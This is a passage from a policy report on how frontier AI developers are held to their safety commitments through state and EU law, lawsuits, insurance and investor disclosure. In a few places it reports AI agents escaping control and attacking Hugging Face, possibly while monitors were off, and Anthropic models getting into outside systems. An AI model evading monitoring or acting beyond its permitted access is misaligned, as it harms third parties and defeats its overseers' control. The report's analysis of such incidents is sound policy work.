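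The attack on Hugging Face may not have been a reportable incident, because no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses have come to light. The clause on deception might apply, but lawyers could argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just acted while the monitors were not running.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. This exemption covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misreads its framework can still break the law by failing to follow it.

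Only the Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for each. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's reported rate in early 2026, takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The fine alone would not persuade a large developer to delay a valuable model by even a day, though several violations would bring a larger total, and a public finding that the company had broken its word could hurt it more than the fine.

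### What a company can still rewrite

Under SB 53, a large developer may change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. A developer whose framework requires two outside reviews before a release could reduce this to one on Monday, release a model on Tuesday, and publish the new text and its reasons weeks later. The law does not forbid weakening a framework, so the Attorney General would have to find some other violation, such as a misleading statement about the release.

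A company can also choose which of its promises become legally binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and left its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that description is right, Anthropic could drop its pause commitment in February 2026 without changing its main legal duties.

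In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. A reasonable argument for keeping the two apart is that companies would make fewer ambitious promises if breaking any of them carried a legal penalty. But readers may assume that the law enforces a company's best-known promises, when it enforces only those in the narrower document.

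OpenAI's legal document contains one real release commitment, which is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels without further safeguards. SB 53 makes this promise enforceable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so the Attorney General would probably need evidence that OpenAI had ignored its own conclusion. The company presents its Safety and Security Committee with material changes "for oversight", but does not promise to wait for approval.

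California could close much of this gap by making a 60-day waiting period compulsory for any change that weakens a framework.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York has opened registration for developers under its RAISE Act, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

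| Law | Status in December 2026 | Applies to | Main duties and deadlines | Checks and maximum fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Follow a published framework; report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
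| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Broadly similar to California and New York | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission able to enforce since August 2, 2026 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; meet transparency rules | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale |

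New York's 72-hour deadline means a state authority will hear about most serious incidents much sooner than under California's rule. Without audits like those in Illinois, regulators depend largely on what developers tell them. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework will pass a company with a weak one. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass such an audit of its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to meet.

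Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the standards, as in American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which governments set the outcomes they want and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, sees the lack of fixed standards in SB 53 as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Rapid change is a good reason not to write a particular biology test into a statute, but it does not explain why each company should decide how strict its own test will be.

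In Europe, the AI Act creates the legal duty, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies a detailed way to meet it. OpenAI uses the same Frontier Governance Framework for California and Europe, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the code. OpenAI promises to write a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not followed the code, and to consider every six months whether its published report on each of its most capable models needs updating. It may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so when releases come quickly, a model could stay on sale for some time with an out-of-date report.

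The European fine is far more likely to influence a large company. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, a 3 percent fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Which laws can stop a release

None of these laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. In California, a developer that has published its framework and system card can launch once it judges that it has met its own conditions. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power under SB 53 to halt a release. The law therefore affects the release decision only if the developer has promised in its framework to hold back a dangerous model.

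New York's publishing and reporting requirements also leave the release decision to the company. The Illinois audits could discourage a reckless release, because executives will know that an auditor may examine it later, but an annual audit will often come months after the launch.

The European Commission has the strongest power because it can restrict a model's access to the market. But developers don't have to wait for its approval before releasing a model, so it is more likely to act afterward. Governments imposed their most direct restrictions of 2026, on two Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, outside these laws. So governments, like companies, have mostly improvised when restraining releases.

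### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model.

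OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. It interpreted the wording as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

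The critics had two good replies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the wording ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Adler agreed. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped the world rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Even if OpenAI had a sound technical reason for requiring fewer safeguards, it could still have broken its published rule.

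OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by adding the condition about autonomy to its framework before the launch and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's Office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and it has not announced a finding about the release.

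A similar complaint would be harder to bring now. OpenAI's new legal framework defines a tier of cyber capability much like its High threshold, but it requires only "appropriate" safeguards and doesn't mention specific protections against misalignment. Critics could still try to show that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, but the company would have the good-faith defence.

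### California sues OpenAI

California's first major case over a frontier developer's safety practices arose from the Hugging Face attack. The state opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued in November.

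The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

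The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. If the state wins, a court could use these older laws both to fine OpenAI and to order it to change how it tests and monitors its models. Such an order could affect OpenAI's releases far more than a $1 million penalty. But this kind of case starts only after something has gone wrong, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

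The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted documents. If this is true, voluntary incident reports are a poor substitute for a regulator's right to demand records, because the company chooses which incidents to describe. If full records would reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets, OpenAI could give them to the state in confidence instead of withholding them.

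### Does European law cover research?

The European Commission's AI Office is investigating the same attack, along with the incidents in which Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so the Act can also reach a developer's foreign rivals.

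On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may first have to establish that the Act applies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents at either company, because they happened during tests. The text partly supports this argument, and the exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers need to find out what a dangerous model can do before they sell it, and a law that made testing legally risky might encourage them to test less.

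Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The Commission might also point out that Article 2 does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never meant its agents to attack real companies, so it could answer that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one, although Hugging Face did suffer a real attack.

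If the lawyers are right, the Act's main protections begin when a model is placed on the market, although it can do serious harm earlier, during training or internal use. A developer could then reduce its legal exposure by keeping a dangerous model in research longer. If the Commission is right, it could fine a company for poor containment long before a release. The better rule would let developers run dangerous tests but hold them responsible for containment. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so regulators need not treat everything before a release as exempt research.

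### Proposals for slowing down together

None of these laws sets a common pace for AI development, so a careful company can still lose ground to a rival that follows the law but writes a weaker framework. To address this, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

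The wait would apply to using a model in AI research, which may matter more than releasing it publicly if AI is speeding up its own development. If a developer takes 150 days to build each generation and needs the latest model to start the next, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle to 225 days and cuts the pace by a third. If AI later reduces the building time to 30 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 105 days and cuts the pace by about 71 percent. The rule would therefore slow progress proportionally more as building times fell.

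Lawmakers would have to define "much stronger" carefully, because a developer could otherwise divide one large advance into several small ones and never have to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would work best if all frontier developers adopted them. Companies would first need to agree on what to measure. If AI progress reached three times its normal pace and AI was causing much of the acceleration, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold for automated research, while OpenAI might still be below its own threshold, which is much higher. A shared limit would need a single definition and baseline, and an assessor with access to every company.

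David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when companies shape rules to serve themselves, for example by making it too expensive for smaller competitors to enter the market. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators that a start-up cannot, and a slowdown could protect the leading companies.

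But Amodei's proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which a company that cares only about profit would be unlikely to want. Lawmakers could limit the danger to start-ups with a revenue threshold like those in California and New York. They should worry at least as much about letting the largest companies write standards they can easily meet. Gallagher criticizes the existing laws for leaving both the rules and the checking largely to the companies.

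Federal politics may prevent stronger rules for now. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove the duties it places on developers without replacing them.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could try to agree on a slowdown without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Such an agreement could leave customers with worse products for their money, and one made for safety can look much like one made for profit.

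In September 2026, Amodei, Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all publicly supported slowing AI development. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that this support amounted to an illegal agreement (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since executives can support the same policy without coordinating their launches. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. The subscribers would have a stronger case if the companies had exchanged release dates or promised each other to wait. But even a failed lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because lawyers may advise executives to avoid the detailed discussions that a safe slowdown would need.

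Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses, but the experts' caution makes sense because a broad exemption could let the largest developers divide the market among themselves in the name of safety.

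Guidance could make clear that developers may share incident reports, methods for testing models and evidence about which safeguards work, none of which requires them to agree on when to launch a product. Four competitors that arranged a common waiting period among themselves would be agreeing on launch timing, so it would be safer for a legislature to impose one.

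## Liability, insurance and investors

A company may also hold back a model because it expects to pay for the harm an early release would cause. Tort law, under which injured people claim compensation from whoever wronged them, creates this expectation without requiring a licence or an agreement among competitors, and it applies to every developer, including careless ones. Its influence on a release depends on how much the company could pay and how likely a court is to make it pay.

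### Six weeks and $300 million

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $300 million by releasing a model six weeks early, before a safeguard is ready, but doing so adds a 2 percent chance of an accident that causes $20 billion in harm. The expected harm is $400 million (0.02 × $20 billion), which is $100 million more than the extra earnings, so society does better if the developer waits. The advantage to society is probably larger than $100 million, because some of the extra earnings would come from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival.

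A company that cares only about money compares its $300 million with what it expects to pay, which may be much less than the harm.

| Most the company can pay | Chance that a court holds it liable | Expected payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100 percent | $400 million | Waits |
| $5 billion | 100 percent | $100 million | Releases |
| $20 billion | 50 percent | $200 million | Releases |
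| $5 billion | 50 percent | $50 million | Releases |

In general, let *G* be the gain from releasing early, *h* the added chance of an accident, *q* the chance that a court then holds the company liable, *H* the harm, and *A* the most the company can pay. The company waits when

*G* < *h* × *q* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

With these figures, a company that is certain to be liable waits only if it can pay more than $15 billion. A company that can pay in full waits only if *q* is above 75 percent.

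The $5 billion company has what economists call the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled accidents in which the people who cause harm cannot pay for all of it. They have too little reason to be careful, because any loss beyond their assets falls on somebody else. The company's owners would lose the same amount in an accident that caused $6 billion of harm as in one that caused $20 billion, because either would bankrupt the company.

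Some companies arrange their finances so that they can't pay the damages they might owe. The economists Che and Spier call this "strategic judgment proofing", and one way is to borrow from lenders who have to be repaid before accident victims. They give the example of New York's taxis, whose accidents rose by 41 percent in the 1990s while many victims could not collect their awards. An AI developer could try something similar by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with little money of its own.

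The largest developers can probably pay for ordinary accidents, but not for the catastrophes that their safety frameworks mainly address. OpenAI's nonprofit alone owns a stake worth close to $200 billion, but much of that value depends on profits that investors expect in the future, and they might stop expecting them on the day a disaster happened. A disaster on the scale of a pandemic could also cost trillions of dollars.

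### What a claimant has to prove

Even a rich company pays only if it loses in court. In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. The company is generally liable only for kinds of harm it could have foreseen.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes two defences a developer might use. It could argue that nobody could have predicted what an autonomous agent would do, or that a user who jailbroke the model broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow the jailbreak defence only for sophisticated attacks, because otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. Safety frameworks also make the first defence harder to use. For example, a company that has published a threshold for help with biological weapons, and tested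 for it, would struggle to argue that such help was unforeseeable.

OpenAI has made similar arguments in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

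Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show that the company was careless. Courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to defective products. In a product case, the claimant must prove that the item was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. A product may be defective because of how the company made it, how the company designed it, or what the company failed to warn about.

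Most claims about AI models concern design or warnings. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family in *Raine v. OpenAI* argues ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Another common test is whether the risks of a design outweigh its benefits, often judged by comparing it with a safer alternative. This test could matter a great deal for a rushed release. If a company launches a model without a safeguard and adds it six weeks later, the later version is good evidence that a safer design was possible.

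Product liability applies only if a chatbot is a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If courts agree, claimants would have to prove negligence instead. A chatbot's harmful output also consists of words, and courts are reluctant to treat ideas as defective goods. The families' best answer is to focus on what the company built, such as a system that keeps a distressed teenager talking, rather than on any particular sentence.

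The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles the question for EU courts by expressly including software and AI. It applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. If these rules raised *q* from 50 to 80 percent in the example, the company that can pay in full would expect to pay $320 million and would wait.

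Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of personal data, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it after an attack. A developer can usually escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could become important for frontier models, since their developers often say that nobody fully understands them.

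### The chatbot suits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. One journalist described this as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). But in early 2026 the company agreed to settle with Garcia and four other claimants, so no jury decided the case and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

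Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died at 16. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to about a week so that it could launch GPT-4o, the model their son used, a day before a Google event. If the evidence supports this, a jury would judge OpenAI's decision about when to launch the model as well as the model's conversations with Adam. The family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, also attributes the harm to the upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

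California coordinated twelve such cases in February 2026, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Of the eight discussed in the claimants' request for coordination, five concerned deaths and four alleged that OpenAI was negligent in part because it violated a statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

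State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other states' attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence that its concern for safety was a pretense, although the pledge was voluntary and no law enforced it when OpenAI made it.

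| Case | Began | State in early December 2026 | Product change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Settled | Pop-ups directing users to mental health help; later, no open-ended chat for under-18s |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | Pending in the coordinated proceeding | Parental controls |
| Other coordinated suits against OpenAI | From late 2025 | Pending | None clearly due to the suits |
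| Suits by nine states against OpenAI | June and October 2026 | Pending | None known |

The suits against Character.AI are the most likely to have changed a product. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company made safety changes "in the wake of the lawsuits". The company gave up conversations with under-18s, which was a real sacrifice for an app popular with teenagers. But senators had also been investigating the company, so the suits were not the only pressure on it.

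On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it would introduce parental controls, and it launched them the following month. The timing strongly suggests that the lawsuit, or the publicity around it, at least made the company act sooner. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but said that few people still chose it. Both changes were to a product that people were already using. No lawsuit over harm to users is publicly known to have delayed the release of a new model.

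### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character Technologies' bankruptcy filing on October 12, 2026 offers a test of Shavell's argument. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, although investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

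Much of what happened next fits the theory. The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would get a working app without the old debts, and people with claims against the company would have to seek payment from the money left in it. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bids as just over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence and certain other assets. The total is about $52 million before costs, and the company's list of creditors has more than 200 parties. The court was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

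In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology, bought out its investors and rehired its two founders. There is no evidence that anyone designed the deal to avoid claims, but it left the people who had gained most from the app's rapid growth with little to lose when the claims arrived. Garcia also sued Google, and suing a richer partner is the practical response when that partner helped create the danger.

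The bankruptcy is weaker evidence that lawsuits can close a careless company. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's account of a court filing, reports that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company would probably have failed even if nobody had sued, though legal costs made its finances worse.

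Character.AI fits the theory badly. It had few assets to lose, yet it stopped offering conversations to teenagers. It needed new investors, advertisers and the tolerance of regulators, and a reputation for harming children threatened all three. A company with few assets has less reason to fear paying damages, but it still has other reasons to be careful. Those reasons may not be enough when a dangerous release is popular and the harm is not yet visible.

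A sale free of claims does not remove every duty. Dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. The platform's buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

### Compulsory insurance

The most developed remedy for the judgment-proof problem is to require companies to buy insurance before they do anything dangerous. In the example, the $5 billion company would have to buy cover for the remaining $15 billion. If the insurer knew about the early release, it would add at least $300 million to the premium (0.02 × $15 billion). The company already expects to pay $100 million from its own funds, so releasing early would cost it at least $400 million, and it would wait.

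Insurance can discourage unsafe releases only if the insurer can see what the company is doing. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve companies' incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful they are, and to weaken those incentives when insurers cannot. If the premium were the same whatever the launch date, a fully insured company would pay nothing extra for releasing early, and would be more reckless than if it had no insurance. An insurer of frontier models would therefore need much the same access as an external assessor, including test results, launch plans and records of internal incidents.

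Shavell also considered requiring companies to hold minimum assets. This needs no monitoring, because the company's own money is at stake, but it can keep smaller firms out of the market even when they would be careful. A $15 billion minimum would exclude nearly every AI start-up.

Insurance has to be compulsory because a company that could not pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point about frontier AI, and notes that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of this "judgment-proof" effect and find that requiring insurance can improve outcomes. Polluters are a reasonable comparison because they too can cause harm far beyond their assets. However, insurers can use many past spills to price pollution coverage, and there have been no AI catastrophes they could use in the same way.

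*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a way round some of these difficulties, modelled on nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable for defined AI catastrophes. The law would cap their total liability and require them to insure against it. A cap limits what developers owe, but it can make the risk insurable and still change their decision about when to release. In the example, any cap above $15 billion would make the company wait, provided that the premium reflects the launch date.

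Insurers have lately been moving to limit their coverage of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, which might respond by demanding that the developer cover their losses. That would put pressure on the company that decides on the release.

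Frontier developers themselves have little insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insured itself for up to $300 million against new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 1.5 percent of the harm in the example. If a company can pay damages, having little insurance gives it a strong reason to be careful, but if the company fails, its victims are left with little or nothing.

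### Punishing near misses and managers

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the claimant's loss, after small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. That way, while the company still had the money, it would pay for the risk it took. The attack on Hugging Face would fit his proposal if the evidence shows that it could have gone much worse.

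The awards would have to be very large. Suppose that releasing early also brings a 10 percent chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. The $5 billion company already expects to pay $100 million for the possible catastrophe, and would wait only if the near miss added another $200 million to its expected costs. That requires an award of about $2 billion, 200 times the damage. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. An award of nine times the damage would add only $9 million to the company's expected costs. Legislatures could try to authorise larger awards for this purpose, but companies would challenge them.

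Managers could also be held liable, since they choose the launch date and may gain personally from an early one. But a manager is even more likely than a company to be unable to pay the full damages. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) studies how to divide penalties between an owner and a hired agent whose efforts nobody can observe, when either may be unable to pay. Suppose an executive earns a $3 million bonus for an early launch and would lose $50 million after a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the executive's expected loss is only $1 million. The company may also have promised to pay the executive's damages or bought insurance to cover them.

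A penalty for conduct before any accident would probably work better. If an executive hid a failed test from the board, the chance of discovery might be 30 percent, compared with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. A penalty of just over $10 million would then outweigh the bonus, and a good internal auditor would make discovery more likely. The law would have to punish concealment or recklessness rather than honest mistakes, or few competent people would agree to approve releases.

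### What companies tell investors

Investors can press for caution even when they expect no lawsuit. A pension fund might own 1 percent of the developer and 1 percent of everything an accident would damage. If it would gain $3 million from an early release but expects to lose $4 million on its other holdings, it should want the company to wait. Founders and early investors, whose wealth is mostly in the one company, don't have this reason to wait, and they tend to have more influence over the company.

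Under securities law, an American company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. If the statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out something needed to make it accurate, investors who bought the shares can sue over their losses. The company is liable even if the mistake was honest. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so they have good reason to check safety claims carefully.

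This may help to explain why Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The earlier version had warned only that it "may imminently" do so. American courts have let investors sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, as in a case over a data exposure at Google. Once Anthropic had concluded that it met the threshold, keeping the old wording would have risked a similar lawsuit. The law that protects many forecasts by listed companies also does not cover a first public offering, which matters because Anthropic based its conclusion partly on models it had not yet built.

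Anthropic had already promised in its policy to report on such matters, but a prospectus also involves lawyers, banks and a deadline. The disclosure still gave little detail. A company can satisfy securities law by warning of a risk in general terms, and listing every possible disaster protects it without telling readers which ones its staff worry about.

Securities law is also poorly suited to enforcing safety commitments because it protects investors rather than the public. Shareholders can recover losses on their shares, but someone injured by a model gets nothing from their case. A statement that misleads the public without affecting the share price may not give rise to a claim. And if investors expect a dangerous release to be profitable, an honest prospectus could raise the share price.

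### Objections to relying on lawsuits

Critics of liability point out that courts award damages only after somebody has been hurt, but a company that expects to pay will act beforehand, as in the worked example. This works only if the company can pay and a court would probably hold it liable, and neither can be assumed in a catastrophe. After the worst disasters there might be no functioning court. Liability can therefore support rules that apply before a release, such as compulsory insurance or testing, but it cannot replace them.

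The suits so far mostly concern harm to individuals. Besides the deaths by suicide, claimants have sued over a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly planned how she should reduce her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*), and over sexual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Parental controls don't stop a model from helping to make a weapon. Companies might even move safety staff from work on rare catastrophes to work on the everyday harms people sue over.

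The individual cases could still affect liability for larger dangers. A ruling that a chatbot is a product would also apply to a claim over a cyberattack, and claimants can demand internal records showing how a company decided to launch. The suits are also widening in scope. Iowa's case against OpenAI includes a separate count over its testing of autonomous agents, and the Florida State case concerns people who never used the chatbot.

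The best-supported objection is that fear of lawsuits discourages candour. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack. A company lawyer who reads the complaints may well advise the safety team to write less in the next system card, or to skip tests whose results would look bad in court.

Staying silent also carries legal risks. A company that knew of a danger and hid it is much more exposed to punitive damages than one that disclosed it, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments anyway. But these rules penalize lies and missing documents more reliably than vagueness, so a company can comply with all of them and still publish a report from which an expert learns very little.

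American courts generally do not let claimants use a safety improvement made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise leave the danger in place. California, where most of the OpenAI cases are, does not apply this protection to strict product liability, so claimants there could use OpenAI's parental controls as evidence against it. Legislatures could extend the protection to candid risk reports. Claimants would then be unable to use a Risk Report to prove that the company was at fault, but they could still obtain the underlying test results. A company would lose the protection if it left a danger it knew about out of the report.

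## Checking whether commitments were kept

A court can order a company to hand over its internal records, but most people checking whether a developer kept a commitment have to rely on public information. They can still judge many commitments if they read the wording closely and acknowledge when the evidence is insufficient.

### A procedure for outsiders

1. Find the exact text in force on the day of the release, including its definitions and footnotes.
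2. Turn the text into questions with yes-or-no answers.
3. Gather evidence for each answer, note the source and the relevant quotation, and ask the company for its explanation.
4. Record the promise as kept, broken, changed before it applied, never tested, or impossible to verify.

Checking whether a company kept a commitment requires knowing which version it signed and when. The White House commitments have two versions. The one companies signed in July 2023 covers models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, while the one signed that September covers models more powerful than the company's own current best. A company well behind the leaders could therefore release its strongest model yet and be bound under the September version but not the July one. Lists of signatories also change. The UK government added companies to the Seoul commitments on February 7, 2025, so a checker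 should confirm that a company had signed before the release in question.

Each question should cover one thing, such as whether the company tested the model before release, whether outsiders took part, or whether the tests covered biological weapons. Asking whether the company tested the model "properly" is less useful because people can disagree about what that word means.

Of the five verdicts, "changed before it applied" means that the company rewrote the promise before the triggering condition arose, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. "Untested" means that the condition has not arisen. For example, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own limits, but none has publicly said it has such a model.

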